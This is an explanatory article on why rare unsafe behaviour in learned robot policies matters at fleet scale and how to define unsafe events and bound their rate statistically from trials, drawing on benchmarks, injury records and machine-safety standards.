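# Rare unsafe behaviour in deployed robot policies: why it matters and how to bound its rate

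## Why rare failures decide whether a robot is safe to deploy

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", into motor commands. Engineers used to write these programs by hand. To produce a learned policy, they instead run a training algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the robot's motions resemble recorded demonstrations or earn a high score during practice. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a large pretrained model and map camera images and instructions to robot actions. A single VLA can attempt many household or factory tasks.

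An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish, and a trial is an episode run as a test. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot finished the task. Safety depends instead on the unsafe-event rate, which is the probability, per action, episode or hour, of an outcome or action that meets a written definition of harm or hazard. This rate is defined only for a given operating distribution, the mix of places, people, objects and instructions the robot will meet in use. A robot that never spills hot water in a laboratory kitchen may have a very different rate in a kitchen with a toddler.

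Testers cannot determine a policy's unsafe-event rate by inspecting the policy, so they estimate it by dividing the number of unsafe events by the number of trials. This observed rate can be zero even when the true rate is not, so they also need an upper confidence bound. They compute this bound from the data with a procedure that, over repeated tests, gives a bound at or above the true rate at least a stated share of the time, such as 95%. After 1,000 independent trials without an unsafe event, the observed rate is 0, but the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 1,000 (with no events, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). This difference matters much more for a fleet than for one robot in one workshop, because a fleet repeats the task far more often.

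### From one robot to a fleet

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each do 200 tasks a day runs 200,000 episodes a day. This total is the fleet's daily exposure. Multiplying it by the rate of unsafe events per episode gives the expected number of unsafe events per day.

| Unsafe-event rate per episode | Expected events per day, whole fleet | Expected events per year, whole fleet | Average wait for one robot |
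|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 73,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 730 | 500 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | about 7 | about 137 years |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the owner of a single robot waits well over a year, on average, for the first unsafe event, and could reasonably call the robot safe. The company that runs the whole fleet on the same policy gets two reports a day.

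A test of ordinary size would almost certainly not have warned the company. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a run of 1,000 trials has a 99% chance of showing no unsafe events. A run with no unsafe events only gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which still allows as many as 600 events a day across the fleet.

Fleets of this size are now realistic. Agibot, a Shanghai robot company, built its 15,000th humanoid robot in June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Far fewer may be in use. If all 15,000 did 200 tasks a day, they would run 3 million episodes daily, and a rate of 1 unsafe event per 100,000 episodes would mean 30 unsafe events a day.

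### Frequency and severity

Frequency is how often harm occurs, and severity is how bad it is. A chipped plate and a crushed hand each add one to a count of events, unless the definition of an event distinguishes them. Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from outcomes that are infrequent, extremely severe, or both.

Insurance records show that a small share of injuries can account for most of the cost, even with older kinds of robot. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims. Most were for injuries such as cuts, bruises and sprains, so a safety manager who tracked only the number of claims would mostly have been tracking minor injuries. The median claim cost $532 and the mean $7,718. Claims in which the worker lost eight or more days made up 15% of the total and 91% of the cost. Six claims for permanent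 total disability, about half of one percent of all claims, accounted for 49% of the cost.

Suppose the fleet of 1,000 robots could run either policy A, which breaks a $5 item in 1 episode in 1,000, or policy B, which causes a disabling injury in 1 episode in 1 million. Policy A would break 200 items a day, a daily loss of $1,000. Policy B would injure someone about once every five days. At $677,737 per injury, the average cost of those six Ohio disability claims, its expected loss is about $136,000 a day. Policy B therefore costs more than 130 times as much as A, even though its event rate is a thousandth of A's. Compensation payments are also surely less than what the injured people lose.

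Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its conventional ones, drawing partly on records from 2016 to 2019. They found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones at the robotic sites, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). They also found evidence that faster work contributed to the extra strains. Because they compared whole warehouses, their results cannot attribute an injury to any particular robot. Whether the robots made the work safer depends on how much weight each kind of injury is given.

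A success rate doesn't measure how often a robot behaves unsafely or how severe that behaviour is. Benchmarks commonly score only the final state of the objects, so an episode counts as a success if the cup ends up in the sink, even if the arm knocked other things over on the way. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, criticise this practice in BEHAVIOR1K, a benchmark of long household chores. They argue that final-state scoring reveals little about safety and can exaggerate how well a policy performs.

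*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores success and safety separately, and its results show that a policy can succeed more often without being much safer. On one set of simulated household tasks, success rates in a group of policies ranged from 43.1% for the weakest to 81.9% for the strongest, while the share of safe episodes ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%. Nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the stronger policies had more unsafe successes: 37.7% of episodes for the strongest, against 20.0% for the weakest. The policy that ranked first on success ranked sixth of nine on safety.

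In another benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), the stronger policies were also safer. OpenVLA-oft, a VLA, succeeded in 48% of episodes, and 12.5% of those successes were unsafe. For ACT, a weaker policy, 37.5% of successes were unsafe. Even OpenVLA-oft behaved unsafely in about 21% of all episodes (6% were unsafe successes and 15% unsafe failures). The two benchmarks' results differ on whether safety improves with success, so you can't tell from a policy's success rate alone which pattern it follows. Both benchmarks measure common failures, such as collisions and disturbed objects. These unsafe events occurred in every second or every fifth episode, far more often than 1 in 100,000, and the results leave open how common rare failures are.

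### Learned policies and shared weights

Any controller can fail rarely, even one that an engineer wrote line by line, but training makes rare failures harder to foresee. Demonstrations mostly record people doing a task properly, and people don't demonstrate dangerous mistakes such as scalding a child. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up in 1 task in 100,000. A training set of 50,000 episodes from the same mix of tasks will contain 0.5 such situations on average, and has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains none, training has no example from which to correct the policy's behaviour in that situation.

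It is hard to predict what a learned policy will do in a rare situation. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in mid-2026, John Keilman contrasts traditional industrial robots, which are "deterministic" and follow fixed rules, with humanoids, whose behaviour is "probabilistic". The contrast is slightly off, because a learned policy can also give the same output for the same input every time. Its behaviour is hard to predict because nobody can list the inputs on which it goes wrong. That behaviour comes from a few billion weights, not from written rules that an engineer could check against cases that have never occurred.

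Unfamiliar cases are also common in the places where companies want to deploy these robots. Homes are unstructured, and the people who live in them are not trained operators and give ambiguous instructions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that current VLAs still tend strongly to memorise training scenes rather than generalise systematically from them. A low rate of unsafe events in familiar kitchens is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in unfamiliar ones.

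Robots of one model often run the same weights, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Sharing a policy changes how accidents cluster, but does not by itself raise the expected number, because expected counts add up whether or not the events are connected. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 200,000 episodes a day produce an average of 2 events a day, whether the robots run a thousand copies of one policy or a thousand different policies with the same average rate.

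If unsafe events occur independently of one another, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, with a mean of 2. About 13.5% of days pass without an event, and a day with ten or more occurs once in 59 years. If the flaw instead appears only with a certain reflective packaging, which reaches every site on the same 1 day in 100, and the unsafe-event rate on that day is 1 in 1,000, the fleet has about 200 events that day and none on the other 99. The average is still 2 a day, but the chance of a month without any event is now 74%, when it would be close to zero if events were independent.

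An operator who sees that quiet month will conclude that the policy is safe, and an emergency team with the capacity for two events a day will face 200. Clustering requires a shared trigger as well as shared weights. If each robot meets the awkward packaging at a different time, the events spread out. A faulty software update is the clearest example of a shared trigger, since every robot can receive it at about the same time. In a similar case with cars, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after a software glitch led them to disregard road-closure signs, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). A single correction can also reach every robot, which partly offsets the risk.

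### What is known of real harm

The record of injuries from learned robot policies is thin. Makers of humanoids told Keilman in mid-2026 that they were unaware of anyone whom one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is some evidence of safety, but it comes from the companies with the most to lose from the opposite answer, and, as Mint noted, their machines were only starting to enter factories and warehouses. We also cannot turn an absence of serious injuries into a rate without knowing how many hours those robots had spent near people.

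In the best-known incident, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The boy was not seriously hurt, according to a Shanghai Daily report quoted by NDTV. The AI Incident Database entry, *Humanoid Robot Identified as Likely Unitree G1 Reportedly Kicked Boy* (2026), describes martial-arts-style movements near children without clear barriers. The kick could as easily have come from a programmed routine or a remote operator as from a learned policy, so the incident is better evidence about barriers than about how learned policies fail.

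Similar doubts apply to most of the other videos. A Unitree G1 that kicked an engineer in late 2025 was copying a person's movements in a motion test, according to the summary in the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). In September 2026, another humanoid in China kicked the remote controller out of the hands of the engineer operating it. Nobody had announced a cause when Khaama Press reported the incident in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. A shop robot in Saratov, Russia, went after a customer who had pushed it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) lists programming, contact sensors and a person at a remote control as possible explanations for its movements.

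Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) adds the case of a G1 that turned unexpectedly during a choreographed dance and struck a child in the face with its outstretched arm. The article attributes most such incidents to software or calibration faults. Some claims are still untested. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a food-delivery robot injured a 73-year-old Arizona State University employee in 2023. Collections like these show that robots can strike people, but not how often, because videos spread when they are startling and nobody counts the performances without an incident.

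Official records are more systematic, though most of the cases in them appear to involve traditional industrial robots, which repeat fixed motions. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read each case. He confirmed 41 deaths over the 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34, and in 32 the robot was moving under its own power when it struck the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Layne believes his keyword search may have missed some deaths.

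Layne doesn't report how many robots were running or how many hours people spent near them, and the death count alone is consistent with very different levels of risk. Forty-one deaths would be one per 24,000 robot-years if the robots ran for a total of 1 million robot-years, but one per 240,000 if they ran for 10 million. The number of deaths stayed fairly steady across five-year periods, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This weakly suggests that the risk per robot fell, but the deaths are American and the installations global, and a robot that works all day behind a fence exposes hardly anyone to danger.

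Records of lesser injuries also lack the data needed to calculate rates. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022; stationary robots caused 54 of them and mobile robots 23. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, but Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. They suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number. For a learned policy, it would be at least as important to record the version of the weights and the number of episodes that version had run.

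### Where ordinary failures, weak motors or barriers matter more

Rare failures matter more as a policy improves. While a policy is still in the laboratory, developers are right to fix common failures first, and they do not need the statistics of rare events to find them. If a policy behaves unsafely in a fifth of its episodes, twenty trials have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. Once the common failures are fixed, the ones that remain are those that twenty trials are likely to miss.

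Weak motors are a better answer for some robots. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told Keilman that the risks need perspective. His company's wheeled machines move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip, so even a bad decision delivers little energy. A robot like that, carrying linen down a hospital corridor, can act clumsily fairly often without hurting many people badly. Legged robots can do more harm because they can fall. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 91 kg). A machine of that weight carries about 90 joules of kinetic energy at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, but it releases about 710 joules if it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. Weaker motors don't reduce the energy released in a fall, and they help little when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

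A physical barrier protects people from anything the policy does, however rare, as long as they stay outside it. Agility, an Oregon company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. For those robots, how often they move dangerously matters less than how often somebody opens the door. People do open such doors. Maintenance was involved in more than half of the deaths that Layne found, and 150 of the 1,076 claims in Ohio involved a caged robot. Emergency stops and other safeguards outside the policy also reduce the danger, but they have their own failure rates.

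Robot makers are trying to remove the barriers between robots and people. In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, as reported in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), and some makers plan to sell robots for use in homes. An International Organization for Standardization expert panel expects to need until mid-2028 to publish a standard on robots that can lose their balance. The objection therefore holds for slow, light or wheeled robots that handle harmless things, and for strong robots behind a barrier that people seldom cross. It does not hold for a robot that is heavy or handles hazards, works within reach of people, and succeeds often enough for a company to sell thousands of them. Whether that robot is safe to deploy depends on the rate and severity of its remaining failures.

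## Defining the unsafe event and the rate to aim for

Before the first trial, testers have to write down what counts as an unsafe event, how severe each kind is, who or what will label events, the unit of exposure and the operating distribution. If they decide these points afterwards, they can favour the policy without meaning to. Suppose the only possible event in 1,000 trials is a robot nudging a glass towards the edge of a table without knocking it off. If the testers decide after watching the video that this doesn't count, the number of events falls from one to zero, and the 95% upper bound on the rate falls from 4.7 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

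### What task success leaves out

Unsafe successes can be even more common than in the benchmarks described earlier. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four policies on 97 simulated tasks, each with a hazard that a careless route to the goal would set off. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. A policy that simply grabs the can topples the bottle and still succeeds. Across all tasks, 71% of successful episodes broke the task's safety rule. On the tabletop tasks in *SafeVLA-Bench*, even the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes.

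Testers should count unsafe events over all episodes, including those in which the robot fails the task. A failure can be harmless, as when the robot leaves the cup on the counter, or unsafe, as when it drops the cup on someone's foot. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, 58% of failures broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successes.

Evaluators should report the success rate alongside the unsafe-event rate, because a policy can avoid some hazards by making little progress on its task. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest rate of unsafe final states in *SafeStage*, 39%, but it completed only about 11% of its tasks, so it may rarely have got far enough to put anything down.

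### Physical limits and acts that are wrong only in context

Some unsafe events are physical violations that an instrument can detect, such as too much force, too much speed or a collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* sets limits of 200 newtons for contact force, 5 mm for the movement of an object the robot should leave alone, 15° for the tilt of a carried object and 87 newton-metres for joint torque. It bases them on safety standards, hardware limits and similar references, not on the behaviour of the policies under test. Its developers also computed a limit on twisting loads but left it out of the scores because they could not justify the number.

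A generally sensible limit can be wrong for a particular task. The tilt rule makes no sense for sliding a bottle into a wine rack, so *SafeVLA-Bench* switches it off there. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke some rule. Either the task forces the contact or the rule doesn't suit the task. A few pilot episodes, kept out of the final count, will expose such rules before the test begins.

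Other acts break no physical limit and are wrong only in context. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of pointing a knife at a person, which is wrong even if the robot holds the knife steadily and moves it slowly. A small change in context can make a harmless act wrong. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) creates hard test questions by having a language model add one statement to a scene so that the right answer flips. For instance, handing over a peanut biscuit is harmless until the scene includes an allergy. HazardArena, a benchmark built on paired scenes, tests robot policies for such hazards.

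Nobody can list every unsafe act. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the commonsense constraints around people as "innumerable". A workable definition therefore needs a general clause (say, any act that an informed bystander would have stopped) and a set of examples already judged safe or unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of safety that can serve as a checklist. For a kitchen robot, touching someone with a hot pan might be a physical failure, and starting the blender before the lid is on might be a procedural one. Carrying on after losing sight of a child would be an operational failure, and pouring bleach into a drinking glass because somebody asked for it would be a semantic one.

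Hospital injury reports are another source of examples of unsafe events. The US injury surveillance system collects about 500,000 cases a year from roughly 100 emergency departments, and the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) bases its scenarios partly on such reports. One report describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case, so an unsafe event could be defined as "leaves medicine within a child's reach". The benchmark tests whether a model recognises danger, not how a robot moves, so its scores are weak evidence of an unsafe-event rate.

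### How ForesightSafety-VLA scores an episode

*ForesightSafety-VLA* shows how much depends on the written definition. It lists 13 categories of hazard. Five are physical: force, heat, distance to obstacles and edges, distance between a robot's two arms, and the order of steps. Four concern instructions, including ambiguous and malicious ones, and four concern vision, such as poor lighting or a blocked view. The developers built 66 simulated scenarios around the physical hazards, then varied the layout, the wording and the camera images.

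Each physical hazard has a safety score that works as a margin. For heat, the score is the distance to the hot region minus the minimum safe distance. A score below zero is a violation, and a small positive score is a warning. If the minimum distance were 10 cm and the warning zone extended 5 cm beyond it, an arm 12 cm away would be in the warning zone. The benchmark adds up how deeply the robot enters these zones (cumulative safety cost) and counts the time steps it spends in them (risk exposure time). These measures distinguish a policy that kept its distance from one that came close to a hazard and avoided a violation by luck.

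Every episode then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the robot succeeded and whether it committed a violation.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | All unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 21% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 36% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 49% |

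For all four policies, most unsafe episodes were ones where the policy also failed the task. Heat was the hardest physical hazard. OpenVLA-oft succeeded safely in 35% of episodes with a heat hazard, compared with 47% of episodes where the hazard was the order of steps. Changes to the layout or the images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did, though ambiguous and malicious instructions also clearly reduced it.

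In one episode, a robot lifted a pot as instructed. Its arm spent about 40% of the episode in the heat warning zone but never crossed the hard heat limit. The episode counted as unsafe because the arm briefly crossed a spatial boundary. The episode would have counted as safe and successful under a definition that included only the hard heat limit. If entering a warning zone had counted as an unsafe event, the heat exposure alone would have made the episode unsafe.

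### Severity classes

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, classes injuries as slight or serious for risk assessment. According to Certifico, a compliance website, slight injuries are normally reversible, while serious ones are normally irreversible or fatal. A household robot also needs a separate class for property damage, because broken plates would otherwise make up most of the injury count.

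Testers must also decide whether to grade what happened or what could easily have happened. A pan of hot oil that lands 10 cm from a child injures nobody, but it could easily have caused serious burns. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* makes a related distinction by asking a model for the severity of the most likely injury before an action and after it. Recording both actual and potential severity takes little effort and keeps near misses, which are more common than injuries, in the data.

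Within a class, a plain count does not distinguish a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500. *SafeVLA-Bench* adds a severity index that rises from 0 at the 200-newton limit to 1 at 400 newtons and stays there, so the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. On its kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst average severity of the nine policies. The index measures only how far the robot exceeded a limit, so equal scores for tilt and force do not mean equal harm.

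### What the labeller misses

Testers can count an unsafe event only if a person or an automated system detects it. If the labeller catches a fraction *s* of unsafe events, the measured rate is *s* times the true rate, so testers must divide the measured rate by *s* to recover the true rate. For example, if the labeller misses half the events, the measured rate is half the true rate.

Luo and colleagues compared their automatic labeller with people who watched videos of 240 episodes. Their percentages imply that people marked 162 episodes as unsafe and that the labeller caught 160 of them, or 98.8%. With this sample size, *s* could be as low as about 96% at 95% confidence. This comparison measures agreement with people, who can miss a brief touch on video, as Luo and colleagues point out.

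Their labeller also had exact positions and forces from the simulator, which a real robot can't supply. In a hardware pilot for *SafeVLA-Bench*, one of the developers labelled each of 40 episodes once, from video. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so the pilot covered only two of the benchmark's eight kinds of violation. It found that 4 of the 26 successes were unsafe, which is probably an undercount.

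When unsafe events are rare, testers can estimate *s* by mixing recordings of staged unsafe acts into the material for labelling and counting how many the labellers catch. If they catch all 20 of 20 staged acts, testers can be 97.5% confident that *s* is at least 83%. If 1,000 real trials then produce no caught event, the 97.5% upper bound on the rate of caught events is 0.37%. Dividing this by the lower bound on *s* gives an upper bound of 0.44% on the rate of all unsafe events. Using 97.5% confidence for each bound keeps the confidence in the combined result at 95% or more. A tester who assumed perfect labelling would have reported a 95% bound of 0.30%. The staged acts have to resemble real ones, because a labeller who spots every dropped pan may still miss bleach in a glass.

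False alarms also become a problem when events are rare. Luo and colleagues' labeller flagged 7 of the 78 episodes that people considered safe, about 9%. This hardly mattered in a sample that was two-thirds unsafe, but at a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms for each real event. People would have to review the flags, and *s* would then be the share of real events that the labeller flags and the reviewers confirm.

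### Actions, episodes and hours

*ForesightSafety-VLA* used 50 episodes for each combination of policy, task and setting. Suppose a robot completes 50 episodes of 600 actions each without an unsafe event. At 15 actions a second, the rate in *SafeStage*, each episode lasts 40 seconds. The 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe events then looks very different depending on whether the rate is per episode, per action or per unit of time.

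| Unit of exposure | Amount tested | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 30,000 | about 0.01% |
| Episode | 50 | about 5.8% |
| Hour of motion | 0.56 | about 5.4 events per hour |

A company selling the robot would be tempted to quote the per-action rate in the first row because it is lower than the per-episode rate in the second. To convert the first rate to the second, let *p* be the probability that an action is unsafe and *T* the number of actions in an episode. If actions are independent, an episode is safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, so the probability of at least one unsafe action is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* = 0.01% and *T* = 600, this is 5.8%.

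Successive actions are rarely independent. The VLA π0.5 generates ten actions at a time, and some violations persist once they begin. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a force violation typically lasted one to four time steps, but an object the robot had pushed too far typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps.

This dependence makes the per-action bound unreliable. If every unsafe episode contained a run of 45 unsafe actions, an episode rate of 5.8% would make 0.44% of all actions unsafe, which is 44 times the bound in the table. 50 clean episodes could not rule that out. The formula also fails in the other direction. If 0.01% of actions were unsafe but came in runs of 45, only about 0.13% of episodes would contain one. The per-episode bound needs only the episodes to be independent, so the episode is a better default for robots that do separate tasks.

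Testers need to state when an episode ends. Luo and colleagues kept each simulation running for five seconds after success, because an orange dropped onto a plate may still roll off. They also assigned each violation to the earliest stage at which the robot should have acted differently, so that one bad decision with several consequences counted once. A rate per hour suits robots that work continuously, but testers need to say whether they are counting hours of motion or hours on shift. If a robot starts one 40-second task every minute, a bound of 0.06 events per task becomes 5.4 per hour of motion or 3.6 per hour on shift.

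### The operating distribution

An unsafe-event rate is an average over situations, each weighted by how often it occurs. The policies in *SafeStage* broke a safety rule in about 70% of episodes, but every task contained a hazard. If 2% of tasks in a real kitchen contained similar hazards and the policies broke rules in them equally often, those tasks would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate.

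Rare situations can still dominate the average rate of unsafe events. If a situation occurs in 1 episode in 1,000 and leads to an unsafe event 1 time in 100, it alone uses up an allowance of 1 unsafe event per 100,000 episodes. The written distribution should therefore give the expected share of episodes with each important condition, such as children in the room, wet floors or hot liquids. If the distribution excludes homes with toddlers, the company needs a way to keep the robot out of those homes.

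The distribution should also cover how instructions are worded, because a test that uses only the engineers' careful wording measures the rate only for that wording. When Luo and colleagues spelled out the specific hazard in the instruction, the violation rate rose from 68% to 78% on tasks where the danger lay in the movement, but fell from 52% to 46% on tasks where it lay in the final state.

### From tolerable harm to a target rate

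The target rate is the number of events the company or regulator will tolerate in a year, divided by the number of episodes that year. The earlier example fleet of 1,000 robots runs 73 million episodes a year. The tolerances below are only illustrations.

| Severity class | Tolerable events, whole fleet | Target rate per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 73,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Slight injury | 73 a year | 1 in 1 million |
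| Serious injury or death | 1 in ten years | 1 in 730 million |

The middle column is a judgement about acceptable harm, which statistics can't supply. The target also depends on whether it limits the risk per household or the total for the fleet. One serious injury in ten years across 1,000 robots is one per 10,000 robot-years. If the fleet grows to 10,000 robots, the policy must become ten times safer per episode to keep the fleet's total fixed. Keeping the risk per household fixed leaves the target unchanged, but the fleet then seriously injures someone every year, on average. A householder may care only about the risk at home, but a regulator has reason to look at the total.

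Trials alone will not establish the strictest of these targets. By the rule of about 3/*n*, that would take about 2.2 billion clean episodes, or 30 years of the whole fleet's work. One way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to count hazards instead of injuries. If 1 in 100 close passes with a hot pan burned somebody, the tolerable rate of close passes would be 100 times the tolerable rate of burns. The target would then depend on the 1 in 100 figure, which needs its own evidence.

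### Why functional-safety figures do not transfer directly

Machine-safety engineers already work with numerical failure ranges. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, a to e, by the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts each upper limit to a rate per task for a robot that does 60 tasks an hour.

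| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Upper limit per 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 167 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 17 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 1.7 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.17 |

IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs), which also have hourly limits. Level d corresponds roughly to SIL 2 and level e to SIL 3, according to the online summary *ISO 13849-1:2023*. Engineers choose the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. A machine needs level e if it could maim people who are near it all day and can hardly get out of the way.

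The upper limit of level d is one dangerous event per million hours. At 60 tasks an hour, that is 1 event in 60 million tasks. The fleet of 1,000 robots would have about 1.2 such events a year. At ten tasks an hour, the same hourly limit allows 1 event in 10 million tasks.

However, these figures apply to safety functions, which are narrower than a policy. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as stopping the arm when somebody opens a gate. PFH is how often the control system loses the ability to perform that action, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. A broken gate switch therefore counts as a failure before anybody opens the gate and risks injury, whereas a policy's unsafe event may be the injury itself.

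Engineers can also write a complete specification for a safety function, but nobody can write one for "tidy the kitchen without hurting anyone". *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, lists what a safety function's specification must contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time and how often the function is needed.

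The calculation behind PFH doesn't fit a policy either. The methods in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) model control systems with one or two channels. A draft from ISO lists parameters that include the average time until components fail dangerously, the share of faults that diagnostics detect, and an allowance for common-cause failures, where one flaw disables several parts together. The models assume constant failure rates, which is reasonable for many electronic parts because they break down at random. A policy produces bad actions on certain inputs, so its rate of unsafe events changes when the mix of inputs changes.

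In ISO 13849-1, mistakes in specification or design are systematic failures, which engineers control through a managed development process. According to DGUV, the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The hourly ranges suit an emergency stop or a speed limiter outside the policy, because engineers can specify what it must do and calculate how often its parts will fail. A company may adopt one in a million hours as a target for the policy itself, but must still show that the policy meets it in the operating distribution the company has written down.

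## Bounding the rate from real trials

Once testers have written their definitions and chosen a target rate, they run trials and compute an upper confidence bound on the unsafe-event rate. The calculation uses only the number of trials and the number of unsafe events, so it works equally well for a VLA with billions of weights and a short hand-written program. The trials must be independent and come from the operating distribution, conditions that the next section examines.

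### A test with no unsafe events

Let *p* be the true rate of unsafe events per episode. One trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester picks a small probability *a*, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = *a* gives the zero-failure bound:

*p* = 1 − *a*^(1/*n*)

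The confidence level is 1 − *a*. For large *n* the bound is close to −ln(*a*)/*n*. The 95% bound is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. The last two columns of the table below use the earlier example of robots that each do 200 tasks a day.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | Time for one robot | Daily events the bound still allows, 1,000 robots |
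|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 6 hours | about 11,600 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.5 days | about 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 15 days | about 200 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 41 years | 0.2 |

The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative. Statistical software can be slightly misleading here because many programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and so has an upper end of about 3.7/*n*.

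Most published robot tests use about as many trials as the first row. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. Ten clean trials give an upper bound of 26%, and 60 give 4.9%.

### A test with some unsafe events

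If unsafe events did occur, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians have had since 1934. It is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer events in *n* trials falls to *a*. For one event, it is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

With *n* = 300, the 95% bound is 1.57%. In general, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which any statistics package can compute. When *k* = 0, it reduces to the zero-failure bound.

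| Events in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Approximation for large *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% | 3.0/*n* |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 4.7/*n* |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 6.3/*n* |
| 10 | 3.33% | 5.59% | 17.0/*n* |

One event raises the bound by more than half. As events accumulate, the bound moves closer to the observed rate, from nearly five times that rate after one event to 1.7 times after ten.

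Vincent, Feldman and Schwager derive this kind of bound for robot policies in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023). They point out that no method can improve on Clopper-Pearson unless it adds its own randomness. They checked their version on Ant, a simulated legged robot that failed if its torso left a normal range of heights. They drew 1,000 separate batches of 100 runs, computed a bound from each, and compared the bounds with a failure rate estimated from 10,000 runs. They set the confidence level at 80%, and at least 80% of the bounds held. Their experiments were all in simulation, but they note that the same formula applies to repeated runs on a physical robot.

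### A tighter bound, tried on a real robot

The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly conservative. Because event counts are whole numbers, it usually holds more than 95% of the time. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound that holds exactly 95% of the time and applies it to a robot arm. The arm's policy had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The arm made 50 attempts in each of two unfamiliar settings. With a second red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, and the 95% lower bound on its success rate was 3.5%. Without the second object, it succeeded 38 times, and the lower bound was 64.1%.

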